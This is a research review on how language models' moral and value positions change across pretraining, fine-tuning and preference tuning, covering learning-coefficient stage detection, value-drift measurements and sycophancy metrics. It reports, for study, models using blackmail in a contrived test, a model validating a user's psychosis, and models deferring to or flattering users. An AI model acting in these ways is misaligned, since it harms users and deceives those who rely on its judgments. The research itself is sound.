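The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes steps much like training steps. Each one moves the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss, pulls them slightly back toward the checkpoint, and adds random noise. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can fail. If the steps are too large, the estimate diverges, and if they are too small, it hasn't settled when sampling ends. If the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak, the sampler moves away to a region with lower loss. Settings that work at the end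 of training can also fail at earlier checkpoints.

A pull that is too strong also distorts the result. With $n\beta = 20$ and $\gamma = 100$, the estimator gives 0.14 for $w^2$ and 0.49 for $100w^2$, although the true coefficient is 0.5 for both. So the estimate can depend on steepness even though the coefficient doesn't.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true values are known, and found it accurate. The true values for transformers are unknown, so only comparisons between estimates made in the same way are informative. The theory also assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true partway through training.

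Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked the estimated coefficient independently in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They took checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters, and rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5. The number of values a checkpoint needed grew linearly with its estimated coefficient over much of training ($R^2$ of 0.98). Some correlation is expected because both quantities rise during training, but such a close linear fit is still encouraging.

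The sampler also works better on large parts of a network than on small ones. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) used the public devinterp software on a small network, and its estimates converged for the whole model and for whole blocks but not for single directions in the weights.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimator throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve of estimates against the logarithm of training time and marked a boundary wherever it levelled off. They looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure only after marking these boundaries.

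| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use word position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to look at the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it |
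| LM5 | From 17,000 | They found no significant change |

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different seeds. In three runs the last stage split further, although the estimates were noisy by then. The method can detect a stage without showing what happened in it. For example, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists the main change in LM5 as undetermined.

The boundaries between stages depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for a plateau. Anyone using the method should fix these choices in advance, which is easy to do. The heavy computation is harder to avoid. Estimates for this one tiny model took about 200 hours on an A100 processor, although later runs with fewer samples needed much less computation.

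A second model learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. In two of its stages the coefficient fell, meaning the solution became simpler. During those stages, performance kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. A model can therefore become less robust as it simplifies, and a test on ordinary cases would miss this.

### A test at a billion parameters

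In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether this geometry reveals where a known mechanism forms. They measured each of Pythia-1B's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks) across all 154 public checkpoints. The model's task was to predict the bracket that closes the most recently opened one, which the final model did correctly about 60% of the time. They identified 26 components that carry out this task by a method that doesn't use the geometry, removing and replacing parts of the network's activity.

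At this scale, the standard sampler moved weights by several times their typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained solution. Ji and colleagues therefore kept only perturbations that nearly preserved the predictions. For each component, they measured total steepness, which is the sum of the curvature in all directions, and the number of constrained directions. The coefficient estimate becomes this number when the sampler is weighted strongly toward low loss.

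At the final checkpoint, a version of the coefficient estimate ranked the components similarly to the effect of removing them (rank correlation 0.64). Changes in steepness between neighbouring checkpoints also followed changes in a component's effect, with a median correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for factors such as the overall loss. However, comparing each component's steepness with the typical effect across the whole model gave nearly the same correlation, 0.50. Steepness therefore mostly shows when the model as a whole is changing and is much less useful for locating the change.

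The count was more specific to each component, but it missed most of the growth of the bracket mechanism. Among the 26 bracket components, changes in the count had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in the component's effect, because these components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained. The same could happen with moral distinctions. If a distinction forms in pretraining and then gains influence over verdicts in post-training, the count might hardly change.

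Within the permitted region, the fourth-power part of the loss changed the count by only about 0.03%, so the difference between $w^2$ and $w^4$, a large part of the case for the theory, hardly mattered. The unrestricted sampler had one advantage, in that its estimates rose as the distance to the last open bracket became readable from the activations, while none of the restricted measures rose.

These results come from one model and one artificial task. The correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the mechanism. They also compared geometry with a known mechanism, which differs from dividing a billion-parameter model's training into stages.

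### Measuring the coefficient on chosen text

A coefficient computed on general text covers everything the model has learned, and moral verdicts would be a tiny part of that. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) narrowed the coefficient by perturbing only one component's weights and by computing the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the training mix.

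In a two-layer model, two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text. On computer code, one had a much higher coefficient, and removing that head hurt predictions involving punctuation and special characters the most. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of such estimates but not their exact values.

No study appears to have computed this coefficient on moral text at successive checkpoints. The experiment seems feasible with public models and software. OLMo 2 1B would be a good first choice because it is small, has checkpoints from every stage, and already has probe dates for comparison. The test set could contain 240 short dilemmas, including both versions of the cookie story, and 240 non-moral questions in the same format, such as whether a soup was hot or cold.

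The usual next-token loss would be a poor choice, since on a dilemma it mostly measures how well the model predicts names and grammar. The checkpoint also wouldn't be at a minimum of that loss on so few texts, so the sampler could find weights that predict them better and return a negative estimate. Ji and colleagues measured how far perturbed weights change the model's own predictions, and the same idea works for verdicts:

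$$K_c(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_c(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,p_w(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

For each of the $N$ scenarios $s$, $p_c$ contains checkpoint $c$'s normalised probabilities for "wrong" and "acceptable", and $p_w$ contains the probabilities after perturbing the weights to $w$. The KL divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ, so the checkpoint is always at a minimum of $K_c$. $K_c$ replaces $L_n$ in the estimator. Each scenario gives one log-odds value, so 240 scenarios can normally constrain at most 240 directions in weight space, which would cap the coefficient at 120. The moral and non-moral sets therefore need to be the same size.

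The random seed and sampler settings should stay the same at every checkpoint, and the perturbations should be small enough to preserve predictions on ordinary text. Repeating the run with other settings would show whether the order of the checkpoints is stable. $K_c$ has to be used throughout SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, because if each stage used its own training loss, the coefficient could jump just because the loss had changed. A boundary that appears only in the moral curve would deserve a closer look, since one that appears in both curves would probably reflect something general, such as learning the answer format.

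The nearest published work is about preference data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, sampled weights around a reward model with 9 billion parameters. For each preference pair in its training data, they estimated how giving the pair more weight would affect the loss on a benchmark:

$$\hat\chi = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_{\text{pair}} - L_n\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the benchmark loss, $\ell_{\text{pair}}$ is the loss on that pair, and the covariance is over the sampled weights. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, $\hat\chi$ is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers used these values to reweight the data and retrained the reward model. Where the wrong answer was longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one, accuracy rose from 42% to 57%. Where style favoured the right answer, accuracy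 fell from 88% to 74%, and where the styles matched, it hardly changed. The new model relied less on style but was no better at judging content.

For moral verdicts, $\phi$ could be the loss on cases where the user states the wrong opinion. The calculation might then identify the preference pairs that make a model defer to the user, which the learning coefficient can't do.

### Why a boundary doesn't favour either explanation

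If the moral coefficient of OLMo 2 1B fell during DPO while the non-moral one stayed level, either consolidation or drift could explain it. Under consolidation, the model may have replaced many separate verdicts about peanuts, shellfish and penicillin with one general pattern about knowingly exposing someone to an allergen. Under drift, it may have replaced them with an even simpler pattern, agreeing with the user. A rise would be just as ambiguous, because new moral distinctions and new exceptions that please raters could both constrain more weights.

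*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to take the second possibility seriously. It extends the theory to reinforcement learning and argues that finite training may favour simpler but less aligned behaviour. However, its experiments used a small grid world, and it leaves language models to future work.

The coefficient also doesn't show which verdicts a model gives. $K_c$ compares a checkpoint only with perturbed copies of itself, so swapping the labels "wrong" and "acceptable" throughout would leave it unchanged. Including the user's opinion in the prompts wouldn't solve this, because a model that always agreed with the user could have the same coefficient as one that always disagreed.

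A boundary is most useful for deciding where to test behaviour. If one appeared 500 steps into DPO, a researcher could load the checkpoints on either side and compare how a change of ingredient and an unsupported opinion affect their verdicts. Some checkpoints away from any boundary should get the same tests, since the bracket experiment suggests that an existing mechanism can grow much stronger without this showing up in the count.

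## Tracking expressed values through fine-tuning and preference tuning

Researchers track the positions a model takes in its replies by asking it the same value-laden questions at every checkpoint and classifying the answers, because activations and loss landscapes don't show these positions. Two studies have done this through post-training. Both found large changes during SFT, but one found that ordinary preference tuning barely changes a model's positions, and the other found that it changes them considerably.

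### Measuring positions on political topics

Bhatia and colleagues built their test from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. They rewrote the prompts as questions, removed the purely factual ones, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, the death penalty and racism. Each checkpoint generated five replies to each of the 550 questions, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each reply supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. For each topic $T$, $v_t(T)_s$ is the average probability of stance $s$ at checkpoint $t$, and the averages for the three stances add up to 1.

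The drift magnitude is the change in one of these numbers over a training phase that starts at checkpoint $t$ and ends at $t'$:

$$M_s(T) = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

The drift time is the fraction of the phase that passes before the stance gets close to its highest or lowest value:

$$\eta_s(T) = \frac{n_{\text{ext}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of steps in the phase, and $n_{\text{ext}}$ is the number of steps until the stance probability enters the 95% confidence interval around that extreme value.

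Suppose SFT takes 6,000 steps, and the probability of a neutral stance on immigration is 0.35 at the start, 0.70 at step 500, 0.74 at its peak and 0.73 at the end. The drift magnitude is 0.73 − 0.35 = 0.38. If the confidence interval around the peak runs from 0.66 to 0.82, the value at step 500 is already inside it, so the drift time is 500/6,000, or about 0.08.

Drift time means little without the magnitude of the drift, because even a stance that hardly moves has a drift time. In one preference-tuning run, opposition to climate action fell by only 0.03, with a drift time of 0.84. Drift time also tends to come out early, because a wide confidence interval is easy to enter and fifty questions per topic give fairly wide intervals. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.35, the average over 50 has a standard error of about 0.05.

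The choice of judge seems to matter less. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of the 25,000 replies that both scored.

A bigger problem is that the neutral category includes both balanced discussions and replies that decline to take a position. The stances also don't record the model's reasons. As Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge, opposing an immigration policy on economic grounds counts the same as opposing it on cultural grounds. Their results can therefore show when positions changed, but not whether they changed for good reasons.

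### Positions move toward the fine-tuning data

Bhatia and colleagues ran SFT on four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They used two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions with answers from an earlier OpenAI model.

Fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The first checkpoint was saved at around that point, so the change may have been even faster. Fine-tuning on Alpaca left the probability of neutrality almost unchanged (+0.01) and raised that of support for immigration by 0.15. The pattern was similar on other topics, with WildChat making models more neutral and Alpaca making them more supportive.

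The datasets lean the same way. When Bhatia and colleagues retrieved the training conversations most similar to their test questions, 62.8% of those from WildChat were neutral, and 61.9% of those from Alpaca were supportive. Although nobody designed either dataset to teach a view on immigration, the models picked up positions while learning to follow instructions.

However, some of this drift is a change in the model's willingness to answer. When asked whether to stop immigration, the Qwen3-4B base model argued for keeping it. After SFT on WildChat, it wrote that it had no personal opinions and summarised both sides. In the stance probabilities, this appears as a shift from support to neutral, but the model may still lean the same way when forced to choose. Measuring the log-odds of a forced choice at the same checkpoints would show whether its position changed or it only stopped stating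 it.

### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with three preference-tuning methods. One was DPO. Another was PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The third, SimPO, resembles DPO but has no reference model. It lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

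where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win. Dividing by length means that a long answer isn't penalised just for having more tokens.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference tuning on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used public datasets, caused little or no value drift. That is right for most stances, but their figures for Llama-3-3B on UltraFeedback include some sizeable changes. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, both more than half the 0.38 shift from SFT. The probability of a neutral stance also fell by 0.05 to 0.24 in all nine combinations of three methods and three topics. Preference tuning seems to have undone part of the neutrality that the model learned from WildChat.

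They attribute the generally small changes to a low "value gap", meaning that the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same position and differ in style or tone. They measured the gap as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities. If the preferred answer has probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 for support, neutral and oppose, and the rejected one has 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10, the distance is 0.07. If one answer clearly supports the topic and the other clearly opposes it, the distance is close to the maximum of 1.41. Most pairs in both datasets had distances near zero. Training on such pairs provides little signal for changing the model's position, though the model can still learn a more confident or agreeable tone.

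### Preference pairs that disagree about values

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts on their topics and had another model write one answer supporting the relevant value and one opposing it. They trained on the pairs twice, first marking the supportive answers as preferred and then the opposing ones. The table gives the change in the probability of the preferred stance for Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat.

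| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
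| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

(Their text describes the 0.46 for immigration as support, but their full results list it as opposition, which fits the preferred answers.)

DPO can overturn positions from SFT when the pairs disagree about values. Bhatia and colleagues describe its effect as amplification, in which DPO strongly reinforces a stance the SFT model already favours but shifts the model only part of the way toward one it rarely takes. The abortion result doesn't fit this description, because a gain of 0.90 means that opposition started at 0.10 or less and ended at 0.90 or more. The gain in opposition was also larger than the gain in support on six of the 11 topics. Support may have had less room to rise, which makes these comparisons slightly unfair, but they show little sign of the proposed asymmetry.

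The DPO loss doesn't predict it either. At the first training step, $\Delta$ is zero for every answer, so each pair gets the same weight no matter how unlikely its preferred answer was. SimPO fits the amplification account better, since it raised support by up to 0.43 but never raised opposition by more than 0.04.

Different learning rates also make it hard to attribute the differences between PPO, DPO and SimPO to the methods themselves. Bhatia and colleagues followed the recommended settings for each method, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of the other two. A higher learning rate changes the weights more at each step, so it could explain much of DPO's larger effect. Running all three methods at several learning rates would separate the effect of the method from that of the learning rate.

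PPO may not always keep a model's positions stable. In another set of results in the appendix, PPO raised opposition on every topic, by 0.16 to 0.54, when opposing answers were preferred. The tables for Qwen3-4B and the Alpaca-trained Llama-3-3B are identical in every cell, so at least one must be wrong. Whichever model the figures belong to, PPO changed its positions substantially.

Racism is the topic closest to a plain moral question, and its results are unusual. DPO with preferred answers meant to support racism lowered the WildChat-trained Llama model's support for it by 0.07. The model may have been resistant to this training, or the model that generated the pairs may have produced few answers that endorsed racism. Reading those pairs would be an easy way to find out.

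### What β does to drift

Bhatia and colleagues state that a smaller $\beta$ in DPO reduces drift by keeping the model closer to the reference, and they cite runs on three topics as confirmation. The usual account is the opposite, that a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference, and they describe PPO that way themselves.

The usual account follows from the objective behind both methods, which maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. The best possible model under this objective is

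$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward. Suppose one answer earns 1 more unit of reward than another. With $\beta = 1$, its odds against the other answer rise by a factor of 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, they rise by a factor of about 22,000. A smaller $\beta$ therefore permits more drift.

A difference in notation may explain the confusion. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the same solution with $\exp(\beta r)$, so a smaller $\beta$ does keep the model closer to its starting point. But the DPO loss that Bhatia and colleagues print uses the usual notation. A smaller $\beta$ could still produce less drift in a short run, because the first gradient of that loss is proportional to $\beta$, but this would be due to a weak training signal, not a stronger pull toward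 the reference. Anyone who wants to limit drift by adjusting $\beta$ should test several values on their own model.

### Ranking 265 values in Olmo 3

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tested an existing model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, at five stages of training: the base model, the Think model's SFT, the Instruct model's SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. A longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes the method.

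The test has 43,960 queries, each of which makes the model favour one of two values without naming either. There are 265 values in all, such as "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity". For each query, a language model compares Olmo's reply with sample replies that range from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each value. The value that the reply favours more wins the match. A Bradley-Terry model, similar to the rating systems used in chess, then gives every value a score $s$ so that

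$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

A value that scores 1 point higher than another should win about 73% of their matches. The scores are relative, so a value can rise in the ranking just because others fall.

The ranking changed most during DPO and the Instruct model's SFT. It changed less during the Think model's SFT, so the effect of SFT can differ a lot even within one lineage. Safety-related values, such as "trauma responsiveness", rose during SFT, which included data meant to teach safe behaviour. They fell during DPO, while values such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure" rose. In one case, the DPO model had learned to validate a user's psychosis.

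Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least. The longer account suggests this is because Olmo's reinforcement learning used only tasks with checkable answers. That explanation is doubtful, at least for the Think model, because its reinforcement learning also included general chat.

Changes in how often Olmo refuses requests may explain much of the movement. Refusing to help someone copy a protected work is often the strongest way for a reply to favour "intellectual property rights", and similar refusals count in favour of many other safety-related values. If a model starts refusing less, all of these values fall together. For many of 12 leading models from other developers, the ranking of values correlated strongly with how much each value depended on refusal. The correlation was positive for the Claude models and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

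Sun and colleagues rebuilt the test with queries and sample replies that did not involve refusals. The rankings were still somewhat correlated with the original refusal measure, so refusal isn't the whole explanation. But the results for the 265 values are clearly not independent of one another, so "Olmo became less safe during DPO" is a better-supported summary than a list of the individual values that changed.

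Sun and colleagues could predict the changes in value scores during DPO fairly well (rank correlation 0.74) using only the preference pairs, without training a model.

A further experiment shows that knowing which answers were preferred isn't enough to predict how a model will change. The researchers ran DPO on Olmo's SFT checkpoint with the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where the preferred answer is usually the safer of the two, but Olmo became less safe. Their explanation is that even the preferred answers were much less safe than Olmo's own, so training pulled it toward them. When raters choose between two bad answers, training can move a model toward answers they preferred but didn't approve of.

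### Why the two studies differ on preference tuning

The preference data may be one reason. In most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs, both responses take the same position, while many of Olmo's pairs match a large model's response with a very small model's, and these may differ in more than style. But the data can't be the only reason, because Olmo's values also changed after DPO on parts of HH-RLHF, the dataset that barely changed Llama-3-3B's positions.

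The measures probably account for more of the disagreement. Bhatia and colleagues asked about political topics, where a model can stay neutral before and after training. The Olmo test includes requests that a model might refuse, and a small, consistent drop in refusals can move dozens of values down the ranking at once. Rankings also don't show the size of each change, and a tiny difference can reverse the order of two values with almost the same score.

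The two results may both come from models becoming more willing to give people an answer. In Llama-3-3B, preference tuning made neutral replies less common on all three topics reported. In Olmo, it lowered the values that depend on refusing. If this explanation is right, preference tuning has little effect on which side a model takes and a larger effect on whether it takes a side.

The starting models differ as well. Olmo's SFT included explicit safety training, so DPO had more refusals to undo. Llama instead started with reticence copied from GPT-3.5. Reblitz-Richardson found that DPO left Olmo 3's moral directions as they were after SFT, even though the value ranking changed during DPO, so changes inside the network don't do much to explain these results.

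The easiest test would be to swap the measures. Putting the 550 political questions to Olmo's five checkpoints would take only 13,750 replies. If Olmo's stances hardly changed during DPO, the disagreement would mostly come from the measures. If they changed a lot, the next step would be to train Llama's SFT checkpoint on Olmo's preference pairs, which would separate the effects of the data and the model.

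### SFT in Gemini

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* also points to the importance of SFT, based on an experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers ran only SFT on the pretrained versions, using Gemini's usual data mix, and compared the results with the production models, which had gone through all of post-training. The SFT-only models performed much like the production models on nearly all the tests, which covered moral and safety dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe replies to harmful ones, cheating on programming tasks and behaviour on 50,000 real user prompts. The researchers had not expected this, and they caution that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

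That caution seems right. *Beyond SFT* (2025) tested several reasoning models and found that the safety gains from SFT depended strongly on the model and did not transfer reliably between families. The Gemini comparison also covers only the endpoints. Later training could have changed the answers to particular dilemmas in opposite directions without changing the averages.

Most of Gemini's behaviour was in place before reinforcement learning, but it may still owe a lot to rater approval, because SFT answers, like those for Olmo 3, often come from another model that has already been through preference tuning. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, tested how much the source of the answers matters. The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, each time with answers from a different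 source.

When trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new model doubted that the year was 2026 and used blackmail in a contrived test scenario, as did Gemini models trained in the usual way. Both behaviours largely disappeared when it was trained on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts. When trained on answers from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, it tended to behave like those models. A third trait, expressing distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, depended much less on the source of the answers.

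About 5% of the prompts led to role-play in the answers. When the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's, the blackmail stopped, but it persisted when they removed the prompts altogether. Doubts about the year followed the same pattern when the researchers replaced the answers to the prompts that mentioned dates, about 7% of the total, or removed those prompts. The researchers don't know exactly which features of the remaining answers transmit these behaviours.

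If moral verdicts spread in the same way, the stage at which a verdict changes doesn't show where it came from. A model that learns to be neutral from WildChat is copying GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences. Raters may therefore have shaped the verdict even though it changed during SFT. A researcher would have to train the same base model on the same prompts with answers from several sources, including some written by people, to trace the verdict further back.

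### Whether a reward model records what raters approve

A researcher studying drift toward rater approval needs a record of what raters approve of. A reward model seems convenient for this because it can score any answer, including those no rater saw, but Christian and colleagues found that its scores also reflect something other than rater approval.

Researchers tested ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Llama. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. In an earlier study, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same preference data.

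The difference held across 54 versions of the question. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models weren't just favouring familiar words. The results for moral foundations are weaker. The rankings of care-related words also reversed, but those of words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not. Llama-based models, for example, ranked authority words higher for both the best and the worst thing, so that ranking doesn't seem to reflect a value.

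Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the language models on which the reward models were built. They compared the probability $p$ that Gemma gives a token with the probability $q$ that Llama gives it:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

The first factor keeps scores low for words that neither model is likely to write, since the ratio between two tiny probabilities can be enormous. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.05 and Llama gives it 0.50, the score is 0.63. If the probabilities are a trillionth and a billionth, the score is close to zero, although their ratio is 1,000. "Freedom" had the highest score of any token in the main comparison, and "Love" had the lowest except for a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma assistants. The pretrained versions of the smaller models showed the same general split between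 achievement and relationships.

Preference data reduced the gap but did not reliably remove it. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a Llama and a Gemma assistant, using identical settings and about 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between them narrowed over the first 4,000 of roughly 9,600 steps, then persisted. With another dataset, about 100,000 pairs largely removed the gap, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two. Two reward models from another group still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

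One-word answers about the greatest thing ever are very different from verdicts on whether someone acted wrongly, so the size of the bias in moral judgments is unknown. In PPO, researchers can still use the reward model's scores to measure what training rewarded, but the bias makes those scores a less reliable guide to what people approved of. If an assistant's verdicts start to score higher on a Llama-based reward model, some of the shift may be toward values that Llama learned in pretraining.

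A simple precaution is to train two reward models on the same preference pairs but from different base models, and to count a verdict as moving toward rater approval only if both scores rise. If only one rises, the original comparisons are the best evidence. For Olmo 3, most of those comparisons did not come from people, so even a perfect record of them would be weak evidence of what people approve of.

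## Testing for drift toward approval

Suppose a user asks whether it was wrong to read a partner's messages and adds that it seems fine. A model that answers "acceptable" may be following this particular user's stated view. It may instead have learned that raters liked answers that clear the person asking, or it may be repeating what most people say about such cases. Papers on sycophancy often don't distinguish between these explanations, but they need different tests.

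| What the model may be following | Comparison that measures it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The present user | The same question with the user stating opposite verdicts | The model was unsure and treated the opinion as evidence |
| What raters rewarded in training | The model's answers beside the answers that won in the preference data | Raters rewarded those answers for good reasons |
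| Common opinion | Verdicts beside survey results, with no user opinion in the prompt | The majority is right |

Most of the research concerns the current user, probably because that test is the easiest to run. It only requires changing a sentence in the prompt.

### How preference tuning got the blame

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues gave RLHF models multiple-choice questions from users who introduced themselves with a view on politics, philosophy or language research. The models tended to pick the answer that matched the user's view, and the team suspected that flaws in human preferences caused this.

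In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether human preference data favors sycophantic answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

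Sharma and colleagues found that training had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly praised arguments that the user liked and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when they sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so they concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too. Later papers often cite this work for the simpler claim that preference tuning causes sycophancy.

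### Planting a verdict and pushing against it

Different checkpoints give different first answers, which complicates comparing how much they yield. Huang and Cai solved this by writing the first answer themselves. Each trial shows the model a short moral account, then an assistant turn that already contains a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable", called the planted verdict. The user then replies, and the model gives a second verdict. Huang and Cai run every account with both planted verdicts.

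The user's reply may state an opinion for or against the planted verdict, or challenge it without naming an alternative ("Are you sure?"). In the control condition, the user only mentions having looked at the question again that evening. The control is essential because models often abandon a planted verdict without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B did so 46% of the time after the neutral remark.

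The study used 240 moral accounts and 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. It measured two kinds of yielding. Let $P(r,u)$ be the probability that the second verdict is "wrong" when the planted verdict is $r$ and the user states $u$, with $W$ for "wrong" and $A$ for "acceptable". Deference is

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[P(W,W) + P(A,W) - P(W,A) - P(A,A)\big]$$

This score measures how far the second verdict follows the user's stated verdict, whichever verdict came first. Its maximum is 0.5, so the Olmo 3 7B base model's score of 0.42 is very high. For that model, switching the user's opinion from "acceptable" to "wrong" raised the probability of "wrong" by 0.84.

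Capitulation is the extra abandonment that pressure causes:

$$S = F_{\text{opposing}} - F_{\text{neutral}}$$

where $F$ is the average probability of abandoning the planted verdict. At the same base model it was 0.54. The two measures are connected by the identity

$$S = \delta + (\kappa_n - \kappa)$$

in which $\kappa$ stands for commitment, or half the difference that the planted verdict makes to the probability of a second verdict of "wrong". $\kappa_n$ is commitment after the neutral remark, and $\kappa$ is commitment averaged over opinions on both sides. The other 0.12 is therefore lost commitment. The planted verdict had a weaker hold on the model when the user expressed an opinion than when the user made a neutral remark.

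Suppose the model abandons the planted verdict 32% of the time after a neutral remark, 86% after an opposing opinion and 2% after a supporting one. The opposing opinion raises the rate by 54 percentage points and the supporting one lowers it by 30. Deference is the average of these two effects, 42 points. Capitulation is the first effect alone, so it is 12 points larger than deference. Some of that gap may be a floor effect, because a supporting opinion can't reduce abandonment below zero.

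### When yielding appears

In most lineages, the model already yielded before post-training. The clearest rise came in Olmo 3 7B, when instruction data entered the training mix at the start of mid-training. Within 2,000 steps, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 and deference from 0.21 to 0.43.

The rate at which the model abandoned its verdict rose from about 0.70 to 0.91 after an opposing opinion, but fell from 0.46 to about 0.32 after the neutral remark. So roughly 0.14 of the 0.35 increase in capitulation came from the model keeping its verdict more often when nobody objected, which is an improvement. Deference, which doesn't depend on the neutral remark, also doubled, so the model did become more likely to yield.

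Huang and Cai also put the user's opinion in the first message, before the model had given a verdict. Deference in that setting stayed at 0.33 to 0.34 over the same steps, so the model was already following an opinion stated alongside the question. Mid-training seems to have made it give much more weight to the last speaker's view in a conversation.

In other lineages, capitulation followed different patterns. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first public checkpoint and showed no trend over 53 checkpoints. In the first version of Apertus 8B, capitulation stayed low throughout pretraining, although the data included instruction-style text, and rose only at SFT, from 0.10 to 0.27. Instruction data during pretraining is therefore not enough to produce the effect.

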